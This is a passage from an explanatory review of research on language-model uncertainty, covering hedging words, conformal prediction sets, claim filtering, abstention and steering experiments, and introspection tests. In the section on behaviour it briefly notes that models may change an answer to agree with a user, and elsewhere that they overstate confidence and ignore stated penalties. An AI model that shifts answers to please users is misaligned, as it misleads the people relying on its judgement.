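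The researchers set the temperature to 1, as Keeling and Street recommend, but report that they obtained the 20 responses by beam search. This method keeps the 20 most probable texts at each step instead of drawing each token at random according to its probability. Suppose a model gives B 90%, C 6% and D 4%. Random sampling would return B about 90% of the time, but a beam search for three answers would return each letter once, for an agreement of 33%. With longer answers, the result also depends on how many ways each one can be worded.

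Liu and colleagues also tried other measures of intrinsic confidence on the factual questions, including the model's stated confidence and the probability it gave to "True" when shown its own answer. The scores below are for answers that models gave without being told to hedge.

| Model | Agreement among 20 responses | Probability of "True" | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
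| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

A model's faithfulness score can therefore fall from 0.55 to 0.01 when researchers change only their definition of what it should be faithful to. Liu and colleagues say they left the other measures out of their main experiments because these agreed poorly with the models' wording. That choice strengthens their negative finding, since the models did badly even on a measure that favoured them, but it weakens the case that the new prompts make models more faithful, because the improvement may be specific to the chosen measure.

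They also tested temperature scaling, fitting a temperature to 1,000 questions with known answers and applying it to the confidence estimates. On a set of science questions, the faithfulness of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.60 to 0.69. According to the later version of the study, temperature scaling can improve faithfulness "in reverse", by moving the estimate of the model's confidence towards the confidence its wording expresses. The model therefore appeared to describe itself more faithfully, although its descriptions had not changed. Because an engineer can change the confidence estimate in this way, the estimate is at least partly the engineer's construction.

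### Could "perhaps" mean something different to a model?

The decisiveness ratings assume that a model uses words as people do. A model that wrote "perhaps" whenever 90% of its answers agreed would look unfaithful, but anyone who knew its habits could still interpret it. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this possibility in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets. For each hedging phrase, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence over the sentences in which it used that phrase. They counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase too.

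Liu and Cohan again measured intrinsic confidence by comparing a sentence with repeated responses, but their formula counts only contradictions. Suppose that 8 of 20 responses support a sentence, 4 contradict it and 8 are unclear. The scoring in *MetaFaith*, which counts each unclear response as half, gives a confidence of (8 + 0.5 × 8) ÷ 20 = 0.60. Liu and Cohan's formula gives 1 − 4 ÷ 20 = 0.80. Two studies that share an author and a general method can thus assign different "intrinsic" confidence to the same responses.

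Within one dataset, the phrases had fairly stable meanings. The average value of a phrase in one half of the data differed from the model's confidence in new sentences with that phrase by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. Across datasets, this difference was larger, at 0.12 to 0.29. The values rose and fell with the model's accuracy on each dataset, so "probably" tended to go with more agreement on easy questions than on hard ones. They were also close together, so many phrases meant nearly the same thing.

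Most models kept the phrases in a similar order from one dataset to the next when sentences without a hedge were included. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the average correlation between orders dropped from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models distinguished between hedging and not hedging much more reliably than between one hedge and another. Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, and its correlation hardly changed.

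Liu and Cohan also gave four of the models a prompt like those that had raised scores in *MetaFaith*. The values of the phrases moved closer together in all four models. In Llama3.1-8B, their typical spread fell from 29% to 13% of their average. Since the score used in *MetaFaith* can reward uniform hedging, both results may occur because the prompt leads models to hedge more often without making their choice of hedge depend more on how much their answers vary.

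Liu and Cohan conclude that the models fail to express their internal confidence faithfully. Their evidence supports this only if agreement among responses tracks an internal confidence, a link that Keeling and Street found missing. Otherwise, they have shown that a model's hedges poorly predict whether it would give the same answer again. That still matters to the doctor, but it doesn't show that the model misreports a belief.

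Training a model to match the confidence it expresses to the variation among its answers could also leave the doctor no better off. If Qwen3-VL did this perfectly, it would describe its answers to Byun and colleagues' questions as about 95% certain on average, but 35% of them would be wrong.

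## What does a conformal guarantee show about the model's knowledge of itself?

A doctor who knows that a model repeats its mistakes may care more about not missing the right drug than about how sure the model is. A conformal wrapper helps with this, because its sets of answers contain the correct one at a guaranteed rate.

### Ninety-nine questions and a threshold

The most common version is split conformal prediction, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains step by step. Suppose the hospital wants sets that contain the right drug at least 90% of the time. It has 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers that the model didn't see in training.

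1. For each question, the engineers compute how badly the right answer fits. A simple score is one minus the probability that the model gave it, so a right answer with 80% scores 0.20.
2. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. For n questions and an allowed error rate α, the position is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new question, they score every option in the same way and return all those that score no higher than the threshold.

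If the threshold is 0.88, the set includes every drug the model gives a probability of at least 12%. If the model gives B 60%, C 25%, A 10% and D 5% for a patient, the screen shows "B or C".

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the 99 old questions and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Drawing all 100 at random from one pool ensures this. If the scores of the 100 right answers are ranked from lowest to highest with no ties, the new question's score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 positions, even though its right answer is still unknown. In position 90 or lower, it has at most 89 old scores below it, so it doesn't exceed the 90th smallest old score and the set contains the right answer. In position 91 or higher, it has at least 90 old scores below it, so the set misses the right answer. The set therefore has a 90 in 100 chance of containing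 the right answer.

Ties between scores can only raise coverage. Without ties, rounding up the threshold's position among the sorted scores adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the 90% target, where n is the number of questions, so coverage with 99 questions cannot exceed 91%. With 95 questions, the threshold is the 87th smallest score and coverage is 87/96, or 90.6%.

These figures also average over the choice of calibration questions. A hospital that draws 99 questions once and keeps its threshold could easily have a true coverage anywhere from 83% to 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 questions, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

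### What the model contributes

Coverage depends on the exchangeability of the scores, not on whether the model is correct, according to *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026). The guarantee would hold even if a random number generator replaced the model. If every option gets a random score between 0 and 1, the 90th smallest of 99 scores will be about 0.9. Each option, including the right one, then has a 90% chance of entering the set, and the average set holds 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 of the four options.

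| Options in the set (random scores) | Share of questions | Chance that the set contains the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.6% | 100% |
| 3 | 29.2% | 75% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 25% |
| 0 | 0.01% | 0% |

The sets vary in size even though the generator has no knowledge. A set with a single drug looks certain but is wrong three times out of four. The 90% coverage holds only across all the sets together.

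A real model can produce smaller sets than random scores at the same coverage. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. With one established scoring method, the sets contained the correct answer 95.0% of the time and averaged 2.60 options. Random scores would need an average of 3.8, so the model's probabilities excluded about 1.2 more wrong options per question. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) gives this kind of comparison a theoretical basis. It proves that the reduction in set size from additional information lies between two generalised measures of information, apart from errors due to the calibration set and the model.

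However, with the simple score above, the wrapper uses only the order of the scores, across questions as well as options, and not the level of the model's confidence. Applying an increasing recalibration map to each probability would therefore move the threshold but leave every set the same.

The sets show self-knowledge to the extent that they widen on the questions the model gets wrong. *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023) compared the accuracy of a model's first choice at different set sizes and concluded that set size can help filter out poor answers. Coverage was also consistent across set sizes, unlike in the table for random scores. An engineer could therefore send questions with large sets to a human, much as others do with questions on which the model states low confidence.

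### Easy questions can hide hard ones

The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all questions. Conditional coverage would be 90% for each kind of question, or even for each individual question.

Suppose the hospital has 800 routine questions, of which the model gets 99% right, and 200 about patients with failing kidneys, of which it gets 64% right. It always gives 97% probability to its choice and 1% to each of the other three drugs. Overall, it is right 92% of the time. With a large calibration set, the threshold will almost certainly be 0.03, so every set contains only the model's choice. Coverage is therefore also 92%, which meets the promised minimum of 90%. But for kidney patients, the screen shows a single drug, and that drug is wrong 36% of the time.

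The engineers can repair this by calibrating the kidney questions separately. The right answer's score on those questions is 0.99 in more than a third of cases, so the threshold rises to 0.99 and the screen lists all four drugs. That is a sensible warning, but it comes from the people who sorted the questions into groups and marked the answers, not from the model, whose probabilities look the same for both kinds of question.

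*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for every possible patient without assumptions about the data, unless its prediction sets are uselessly large. The practical alternative is to choose groups in advance and guarantee coverage for each. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) shows that the ordinary method amounts to fitting one constant threshold, and instead lets the threshold depend on chosen features of the question.

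When exchangeability fails, even average coverage can fall far below the target. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five conventional models (not language models) that predict chronic kidney disease. Four of them met a 90% coverage target on data like those used for calibration. On another set of hospital records, all five had coverage between 21% and 25%, less than the 50% expected from picking one of the two possible answers at random.

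A language model can itself change between calibration and use. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports that, with a coverage target of 70% and matched calibration, Qwen2.5-7B's coverage was 69.9% and its average set had 0.79 answers. In the worst mismatch, coverage fell to about 62% and the average set shrank to 0.69 answers. Someone who took smaller sets as a sign of greater confidence would have thought the model was more confident when its sets missed the correct answer more often.

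### Sampling answers until the set suffices

Engineers can't score every possible text, so free-form answers need a different procedure. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) build the set by sampling. They draw one answer at a time, discard it if the model gives it too low a probability or it is too similar to an earlier one, and stop when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough or after 20 draws.

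The method calibrates the three cut-offs together. For each combination, it counts the calibration questions whose set contains no acceptable answer, then uses that count to test whether the true failure rate is below the limit, correcting for the number of combinations tried. Among the combinations that pass, it chooses one that gives small sets and wastes few samples. If none passes, it abstains.

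When the answer set is built by sampling, the guarantee requires the model to be able to produce an acceptable answer. A multiple-choice wrapper can always add options until the truth is among them, but a sampler can add only what the model produces. If a model finds an acceptable answer within 20 draws on only 70% of questions, no stopping rule limited to 20 draws can reach 90% coverage. That limit reflects how much the model knows, which is different from whether it can tell when it doesn't know.

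Quach and colleagues tested how much the model's own probabilities help by comparing their method with one that draws the same number of answers for every question. If each draw had an independent 40% chance of being right, five draws would include a right answer 92% of the time. On trivia questions answered by LLaMA-13B, the methods that used the model's probabilities produced sets less than half as large as the fixed-number method's, averaged over the error limits tested. For news summaries and X-ray reports, the fixed-number method produced sets of competitive size but took more unnecessary samples than the best alternative.

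### Removing claims from an answer

The system in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) returns a single text. GPT-4 splits an answer into claims, a scoring method rates each one, and the system removes those below a threshold and merges the rest. Removing a detail, like adding an option to a set, makes the answer more likely to be correct. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is more likely to be true than "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville" because it allows more birthplaces.

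The calibration step computes, for each answer in the calibration set, the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim. Suppose an answer has four claims scoring 5, 4, 3 and 2, and only the third is false. The cut-off has to be above 3, which also removes the true claim that scored 2. With 99 answers and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest of these cut-offs. The rank argument then guarantees that at least 90% of filtered answers contain no false claim. An empty answer counts as correct, so the guarantee can always be met, and even random scores would meet it by removing more claims.

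Mohri and Hashimoto checked 50 GPT-4 answers by hand in each of three datasets. Their best method scored a claim by how many of five other sampled answers contained it. Removing about half the claims raised the share of short biographies without a false claim from about 30% to 80%. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim by about 15 points, as did removing a tenth in mathematics.

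Another score was GPT-4's stated confidence in each claim. The prompt defined 1 as an obvious fact and 0 as a claim "very obscure or difficult for anyone to know". A model that follows this instruction rates how hard a fact is for people in general to know. That rating can be useful for filtering claims, but it is not a judgement about the model's own reliability.

In one case, GPT-4 wrote a biography of a Colombian high jumper with a birth date, a gold medal and a personal best of 2.31 metres. After filtering, the text began "I'm uncertain about the specific details" and recommended a search engine. The prompt for merging claims had told GPT-4 to reply that it didn't know enough if it received no facts. So the admission of doubt appeared because a threshold fitted to marked answers had apparently removed every claim. Disagreement among GPT-4's samples played a part, but a laxer threshold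 would have left some of the confident biography in place without any change in the model.

### The cost of a higher guarantee

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found the filter too severe and uneven. Filtering with a 90% guarantee removed almost all of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer to a question about the shingles vaccine. Across several sets of medical questions, filtering at that level kept an average of 24% of the claims. Using a fitted, weighted combination of four existing scores, one of which was the claim's position in the answer, raised this to 39%.

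They also let the guarantee vary by question. A regression fitted to marked answers predicts the guarantee level at which the filter will keep at least 70% of an answer's claims. At a level of 63%, the filter kept nearly all of the vaccine answer. The levels ranged from about 50% to 85% and matched how often the filtered answers were free of false claims. As before, the result is a percentage beside an answer, and that percentage comes from outside the model.

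A marginal guarantee holds only on average, so error rates can still vary between subjects. In biographies, the error rate after ordinary filtering depended on how many people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Cherian and colleagues' conditional method evened this out by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones, as someone aware of the limits of their knowledge would. But page views helped to set the threshold, so this pattern doesn't by itself show that the model had that awareness.

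*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found the same trade-off in models that answer with the help of retrieved documents. Distractors, which are plausible but false claims, broke the guarantee when they appeared only at test time. Adding distractors to the calibration data restored it, but the outputs were then often empty, especially in mathematics, because the scores didn't reliably separate right steps from wrong ones.

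Filtering claims one by one also works badly for reasoning. If a filter removes a patient's weight but keeps the dose calculated from it, the dose has no support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore filters reasoning so that the remaining claims are coherent as well as factual. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this assumes we already know which steps depend on which.

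### Is set size self-knowledge?

One argument for treating set size as the model's own uncertainty is that it depends on the model's own scores. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) describes the sets as calibrated to be larger when the model is less certain, and Angelopoulos and Bates likewise call size an indicator of the model's certainty. When sets are much smaller than random ones and widen on the questions the model gets wrong, the model's probabilities must contain information about its errors.

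But Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the coverage guarantee doesn't imply that prediction sets will be larger for harder inputs, so engineers have to check this separately. In the kidney example, the model is wrong with 97% confidence and still gets a small set, so the set is as misleading as the stated confidence.

Set size also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the model. In the MMLU tests, a method designed to return single answers had the same 95.0% coverage as the established method and nearly the same average size, 2.63 options. But 54% of its sets had more than one option, compared with 78% for the established method. If a set with several options means that the model is unsure, then how often the same model is unsure depends on the method used.

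The target rate matters even more. Suppose a model gives B 45%, C 35%, A 11% and D 9%. A 99% target might admit every option above 2%, so the set contains all four. A 90% target might admit those above 12%, which leaves B and C. A 70% target might admit only those above 50%, which leaves the set empty. An empty set is smaller than a set of one, but here it reflects more doubt. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.79 answers per set, so at least a fifth of its sets were empty. An empty set can't describe what a model believes, because nobody who knows that one of four drugs is right could believe that none of them is.

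A conformal set can also reflect aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the unpredictability of the world, or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. If two drugs each work for half of all patients with certain symptoms, even a perfect expert would list both. A poorly informed model might list two drugs when one is better, because it has never learned which. Only the second case reflects limits in the model's knowledge. Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the classifiers usually used in conformal prediction can represent only aleatoric uncertainty.

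*What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares split conformal prediction with the full version, which refits the model with the new question included, once for each possible answer. It finds that the difference between the two set sizes, rather than the size of an ordinary set, is related to the model's epistemic uncertainty. One reason is that a model with little evidence about a question shifts easily towards whatever answer it is trained on, an effect that fades with stronger models or more data. The difference is a better candidate for a measure of what the model doesn't know, but refitting a large language model for every candidate answer would take a huge amount of computation. Engineers also have to experiment on the model to obtain this measure.

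Small sets that widen in the right places are therefore good evidence that the model meets the criterion of information. They are not evidence that it meets the criterion of scale, because the engineers choose the 90% and the marked answers set the threshold. They also can't show use or report, because the wrapper, like a recalibration map, works only on the model's output. The doctor's screen may show "B or C" while the model still recommends B.

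## How can one test whether a model uses its own uncertainty?

A model that never receives the set on the doctor's screen may still act on its own uncertainty, and researchers have to look at its behavior to find out. Philosophers call a state's typical causes and effects its functional role. For example, an odd body weight on a prescription makes Ruth, the pharmacist, uneasy, and her unease makes her recalculate the dose. Mentalists hold that a credence is a state with this kind of role.

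An unsure model might decline to answer, ask for help, look something up, change its answer or bet less on its answer being right. These behaviors can also have other causes. A model may decline because its developers trained it to avoid a subject, search because the prompt tells it to, or change its answer to agree with the user.

### Predicting conduct and causing it

Suppose the pharmacy has a rule that staff must recalculate every child's dose, and Ruth also feels uneasy about children's doses. Her unease predicts when she recalculates, but the rule makes her do it. A colleague could discover this by reassuring her and seeing that she recalculates anyway. Similarly, a number that predicts when a model declines may reflect the state that makes it decline or only accompany the real cause.

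The hidden number that Smolin and Wilder inferred for each case predicts the models' decisions very well. For the strongest models, it explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation, and it predicted decisions even in a field and a wording that Smolin and Wilder had left out when they fitted their statistical model. But they changed only the prompts, not the models' internals, so a model's decisions about a patient might agree because one degree of belief causes them all, or because the model works out each decision separately from the same facts.

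### An abstention experiment in four phases

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a model's confidence affects its behavior. They asked models factual questions with four options, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010, and mainly analyzed GPT-4o.

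In Phase 1, GPT-4o had to choose one of the four options on each of 1,000 questions, and it got 63.7% right. The researchers took the probability it gave to its choice and recalibrated it with a temperature of 4.1, fitted on another 1,000 questions. They also showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence in words, from "no chance" to "almost certain".

Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to see whether confidence from Phase 1 predicted these abstentions:

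chance of abstaining = σ(b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × difficulty)

They measured a question's difficulty by how often GPT-4o got it right over 20 runs with the options shuffled. A fuller version of the analysis also included a score for how easy it was to find relevant text on Wikipedia and ten numbers summarising the question's meaning. A rise of one standard deviation in confidence cut the odds of abstaining by about 63%, a standardised effect (0.99) about ten times as large as any other predictor's. At a recalibrated confidence of about 77%, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain.

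Confidence predicted abstention better than the other predictors did, but still weakly. Its pseudo-R² was 0.106, where 0 is no better than giving every question the same chance of abstention and 1 is a perfect fit. The ten numbers for each question's meaning captured only 23% of the variation in the representation they came from, so topic may matter more than the comparison suggests. The prompt also falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, so the model could have abstained because it doubted the question rather than its answer.

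GPT-4o also did not abstain very selectively. Its accuracy on the 43.4% of questions it answered was 69.1%, only 5.4 points higher than before. Its recalibrated confidence had an AUROC of 0.746. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an outside rule that kept the 43.4% of answers with the highest confidence would have given an accuracy of about 82%.

Phase 3 used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations the researchers could change. From the questions it had answered correctly, they took 25 in which it clearly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 in which the two were close. They subtracted the average activations in the close cases from the average in the clear cases. They then added this difference to the model's activations or subtracted it while the model worked on 500 other questions. Averaged over the layers they tested, the strongest push towards abstaining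 raised the abstention rate from about 28% to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards answering lowered it to 7.0%. The researchers estimated that 67.1% of the effect passed through a shift in confidence between the real answers and abstention, and 26.2% through a change in how the model turned a given confidence into a choice.

In Phase 4, the models were told to answer only if they were more than a certain percentage sure, and otherwise to choose "5" to ask an all-knowing adviser. The threshold ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The models abstained more as it rose, and their confidence from Phase 1 still helped predict which questions they would abstain on. For GPT-4o, the pseudo-R² rose from 0.105 with the threshold alone to 0.241 with confidence added.

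| Model | Fitted temperature | Abstained in Phase 2 | Confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain, Phase 2 | Instructed threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain at 80% confidence, Phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 56.6% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.1 | 27.2% | 38% | 54% |
| Qwen 80B | 4.9 | 43.8% | 68% | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 29.3 | 82.0% | 74% | 76% |

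Getting models to abstain took some effort. Gemma hardly responded to the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, so the researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain most at a threshold of 100%. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of the questions in Phase 2. A regression on so few abstentions would be imprecise, but Llama's low abstention rate is also evidence about whether models act on their doubts. The finding that confidence predicts abstention in every model therefore applies only to models that abstain fairly often.

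### What did the steering change?

The large effect in Phase 3 shows that a state in Gemma's middle layers controls whether it abstains. It is less clear that this state is confidence. The researchers chose the two sets of questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. The difference between the sets may therefore include a tendency to output "5", the abstain option. Strengthening that tendency would make the model abstain more even if it had nothing to do with doubt.

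The 67.1% doesn't settle this, because of how the researchers measured confidence. Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when "5", the abstention option, was more probable than each of the four answers. Without steering, its best answer had an average probability of 37% and abstention had 25%. For a question with these values, any steering that narrows the gap by more than 12 points makes the model abstain, whatever the steering represents. The shift in confidence that supposedly explains the effect is this same change in the gap. Kumaran and colleagues recognised a similar problem in Phase 4, where probabilities measured with the abstention option present already reflected the decision to abstain.

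They made this choice because steering works best with a direction taken from the same situation in which it is applied. But the two sets differed in their best answers as well as in their probability of abstaining. The best answer averaged 64% in the clear cases and 29% in the close ones. So the direction probably mixes confidence in an answer with readiness to abstain, and the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from each.

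A cleaner test would take the direction from questions with no option to abstain, then check whether pushing along it changes abstention. Kumaran did something close to this with Gemma 4 in a later study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. The study took a direction specific to the model's stated confidence from activations just after the model had answered, before any mention of abstaining. Pushing along this direction changed how often the model later abstained. This is better evidence that something like confidence guides the model's behavior, because the model hadn't yet seen the option to abstain, so the direction couldn't have been a readiness to choose it.

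### On whose scale is 77%?

GPT-4o never received the recalibrated confidence. The researchers computed it afterwards, with a temperature chosen to make confidence match accuracy. If a question had only two plausible options, a recalibrated 77% would correspond to a raw probability of about 99.3%:

ln(0.77 ÷ 0.23) × 4.1 = 4.95, and σ(4.95) = 0.993

If the other 23% were spread evenly over three options, the raw probability would be 99.98%. In the two-option case, the same abstentions would give an indifference point of 92% with a temperature of 2 instead of 4.1, and 65% with a temperature of 8, although GPT-4o would behave the same way in each case.

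The 77% figure also depends on the choice of regression. With confidence as the only predictor, the published coefficients give an indifference point of 2.746 ÷ 4.871, or 56%. The full regression, with the other predictors at their averages, gives about 77%. The gap is surprisingly large, since the extra predictors improve the fit only a little.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that recalibration brings a confidence score closer to the model's own uncertainty because it better decodes the model's hidden confidence. Together with the other predictors, recalibrated confidence gave a pseudo-R² of 0.153 for GPT-4o's abstentions, compared with 0.063 for raw probabilities. The other three models showed the same pattern.

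The spacing of the probabilities may explain much of this. The regression assumes that the log-odds of abstaining change in proportion to confidence, so it treats raw probabilities near 100% as almost equal. A temperature of 4.1 spreads them out. Standardizing both scores was meant to rule out a scaling effect, but it couldn't have changed the fit, because an ordinary logistic regression adjusts its coefficients to any constant stretching or shifting of a predictor. A fairer comparison would use log-odds instead of probabilities. With two options, recalibration only divides the log-odds by 4.1, so the raw and recalibrated scores would predict abstention equally well.

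Phase 4 offers a way to look for the model's own scale, because the prompt states a threshold in per cent. When GPT-4o's recalibrated confidence in an answer was 80%, which would be a raw probability of 99.7% in the two-option case, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at an instructed threshold of 46%. A behaviourist might say the model is 46% sure, if it understood the instruction and had no other reason to ask the adviser. The researchers say instead that GPT-4o is conservative and treats errors as worse than unnecessary abstentions. Its choices fit both descriptions, because a cautious model that is 80% sure and a neutral one that is 46% sure would switch at the same threshold.

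### When the stakes change

One way to separate doubt from caution is to change what a mistake costs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty λ for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability c should answer if

c − (1 − c) × λ ≥ 0, which means c ≥ λ ÷ (1 + λ)

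With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model should answer if it is at least 50% sure, and with a penalty of 10, only if it is at least 91% sure. The researchers varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, which is appropriate because the penalty isn't evidence about the answer. But the models also kept answering almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-nano's decisions matched the rule applied to its stated confidence only 19% of the time at penalties of 10 or more. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

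The researchers then applied the rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On the hard questions, this raised the average score of each of the ten models, for example from −0.54 to −0.09 for GPT-5-mini, after adjusting for the size of the penalty. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models often have access to their uncertainty but don't act on it. But every model still scored below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. The stated confidence on these questions was far too high, with an ECE of 0.47 or more for every model, so much of the benefit probably came from answering less often.

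Barkan, Black and Sourbut got a more favourable result in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025). They offered each model a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task, which it could accept or decline. The model earned a dollar if it accepted a contract and succeeded, and lost one if it accepted and failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that it could solve about half. All the models were overconfident, but their decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chances of success.

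The two studies conflict less than they seem to. When gains and losses are equal, accepting is right at any confidence above 50%, so an overconfident model can accept nearly everything and still look consistent. Wang and colleagues also found good agreement at penalties of up to 5, but agreement fell sharply at penalties of 10 and above. Barkan and colleagues also estimated each model's attitude to risk from its decisions, so a wide range of choices can count as rational.

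The contracts did show one change that mostly did not appear in stated confidence. As its successes and failures built up in the conversation, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances to about half of the contracts, which is the right share, while its predicted success rate fell much less and stayed too high. Barkan and colleagues read this as caution about risk. Alternatively, the record may have lowered the estimate the model acted on more than the one it stated. Offering the same contract at several prices would help separate these explanations, because doubt about one kind of task should lower the price at which the model accepts that kind, while general caution should affect all kinds.

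Even then, a model may ignore the stakes it is given. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Yamin and colleagues' finding that models tend to fall back on their own preferences instead of adopting the user's. Such a model could use its uncertainty and still fail Wang and colleagues' test, because it would apply the same cut-off whatever the penalty. A useful experiment therefore has to vary the model's uncertainty while keeping the stakes fixed, and also vary the stakes while keeping its uncertainty fixed.

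### When words and decisions diverge

Stated confidence predicted abstention independently of the recalibrated probabilities in all four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed. This is odd if stated confidence is an estimate of being right, because it predicted correctness much less well than those probabilities did. For GPT-4o, its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.546, barely above chance. Recalibrating stated confidence with isotonic regression cut its expected calibration error from 0.266 to 0.001, but it still predicted abstention independently, as one would expect because isotonic regression mostly preserves order.

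Kumaran's later study examined this gap in eight models. Each model answered questions, rated its confidence and then decided whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Averaged over the models, question sets and prompts, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. For recalibrated token probabilities, the difference was close to zero.

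Stated confidence would predict abstention somewhat better than correctness even if it were only a noisy estimate of being right. If a model abstains whenever that estimate falls below a cut-off, the estimate predicts abstention perfectly but correctness only imperfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities explained, in the four models that don't reason before answering. The remainder still predicted whether a model abstained, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not whether its answer was correct, with a median of 0.49. He concludes that stated confidence mainly expresses a readiness to commit to an answer.

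Stated confidence could still be a credence despite Kumaran's results. The gambler's confidence is a credence even though it also predicts his bets better than it predicts the race. The results could come from a model that is confident for poor reasons and acts on that confidence, or from one whose stated confidence expresses a readiness to commit to an answer rather than an estimate of anything. In either case, recalibrating the number gives a hospital a better estimate of accuracy but doesn't help it predict which answers the model will stick to.

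*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) uses a game in which a model can answer a question or delegate it. The model's choices were usually more closely related to the entropy of its answers in a baseline test than its stated confidence was, and less closely related to surface signs that a question is hard. A model may rely partly on those surface signs when asked how sure it is, but more on its own answer probabilities when deciding whether to delegate. If so, its choices are better evidence of its uncertainty than its stated confidence.

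A change of answer is harder to interpret. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model answered, received advice from another model and then answered again. Its confidence was 0.21 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it could see its first answer than when it couldn't. When it couldn't see that answer and the advice opposed it, the model changed its answer up to 85% of the time. It also gave opposing advice more weight than supporting advice. So a model that changes its answer may be acting on doubt, but how much it doubts depends on whether it can see its earlier answer, and being able to see it isn't evidence about the question.

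### Does the report depend on an inner state?

The criterion of report also needs a causal test. A model that writes "I am 70% sure" may be describing its own state or judging the question as any reader would. Researchers who study introspection try to separate these. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions:

- It describes the internal state correctly.
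- It would change if that state changed.
- Its link to the state runs inside the model, so the model isn't inferring the state from text it has already written.
- It arises from a representation of the state itself, not from a direct translation of the state into words.

In concept injection, researchers add the activation pattern for a concept to a model and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes answer correctly, but warns that the setting is unlike anything they encounter in training or use. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which researchers injected the pattern for text in capital letters and the model mentioned an "overly intense, high-volume concept". In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers inject the concept during the first turn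 of a conversation and remove it before asking the question. The text is then the same with and without the injection, so a correct answer has to depend on the model's hidden states. But a correct answer doesn't require the model to monitor itself, because the injected pattern may persist and affect the later answer.

The same method could test reports of confidence. Researchers would change the model's activations to make it less sure, keep the text the same, and see whether its stated confidence falls. They would also have to show the text to another model. In Kumaran and colleagues' study, the model rated its confidence after seeing the question, the options and its own answer, all of which another model could read. If a different model's rating predicted the first model's abstentions just as well, the first model's rating wouldn't show any special access to its own state.

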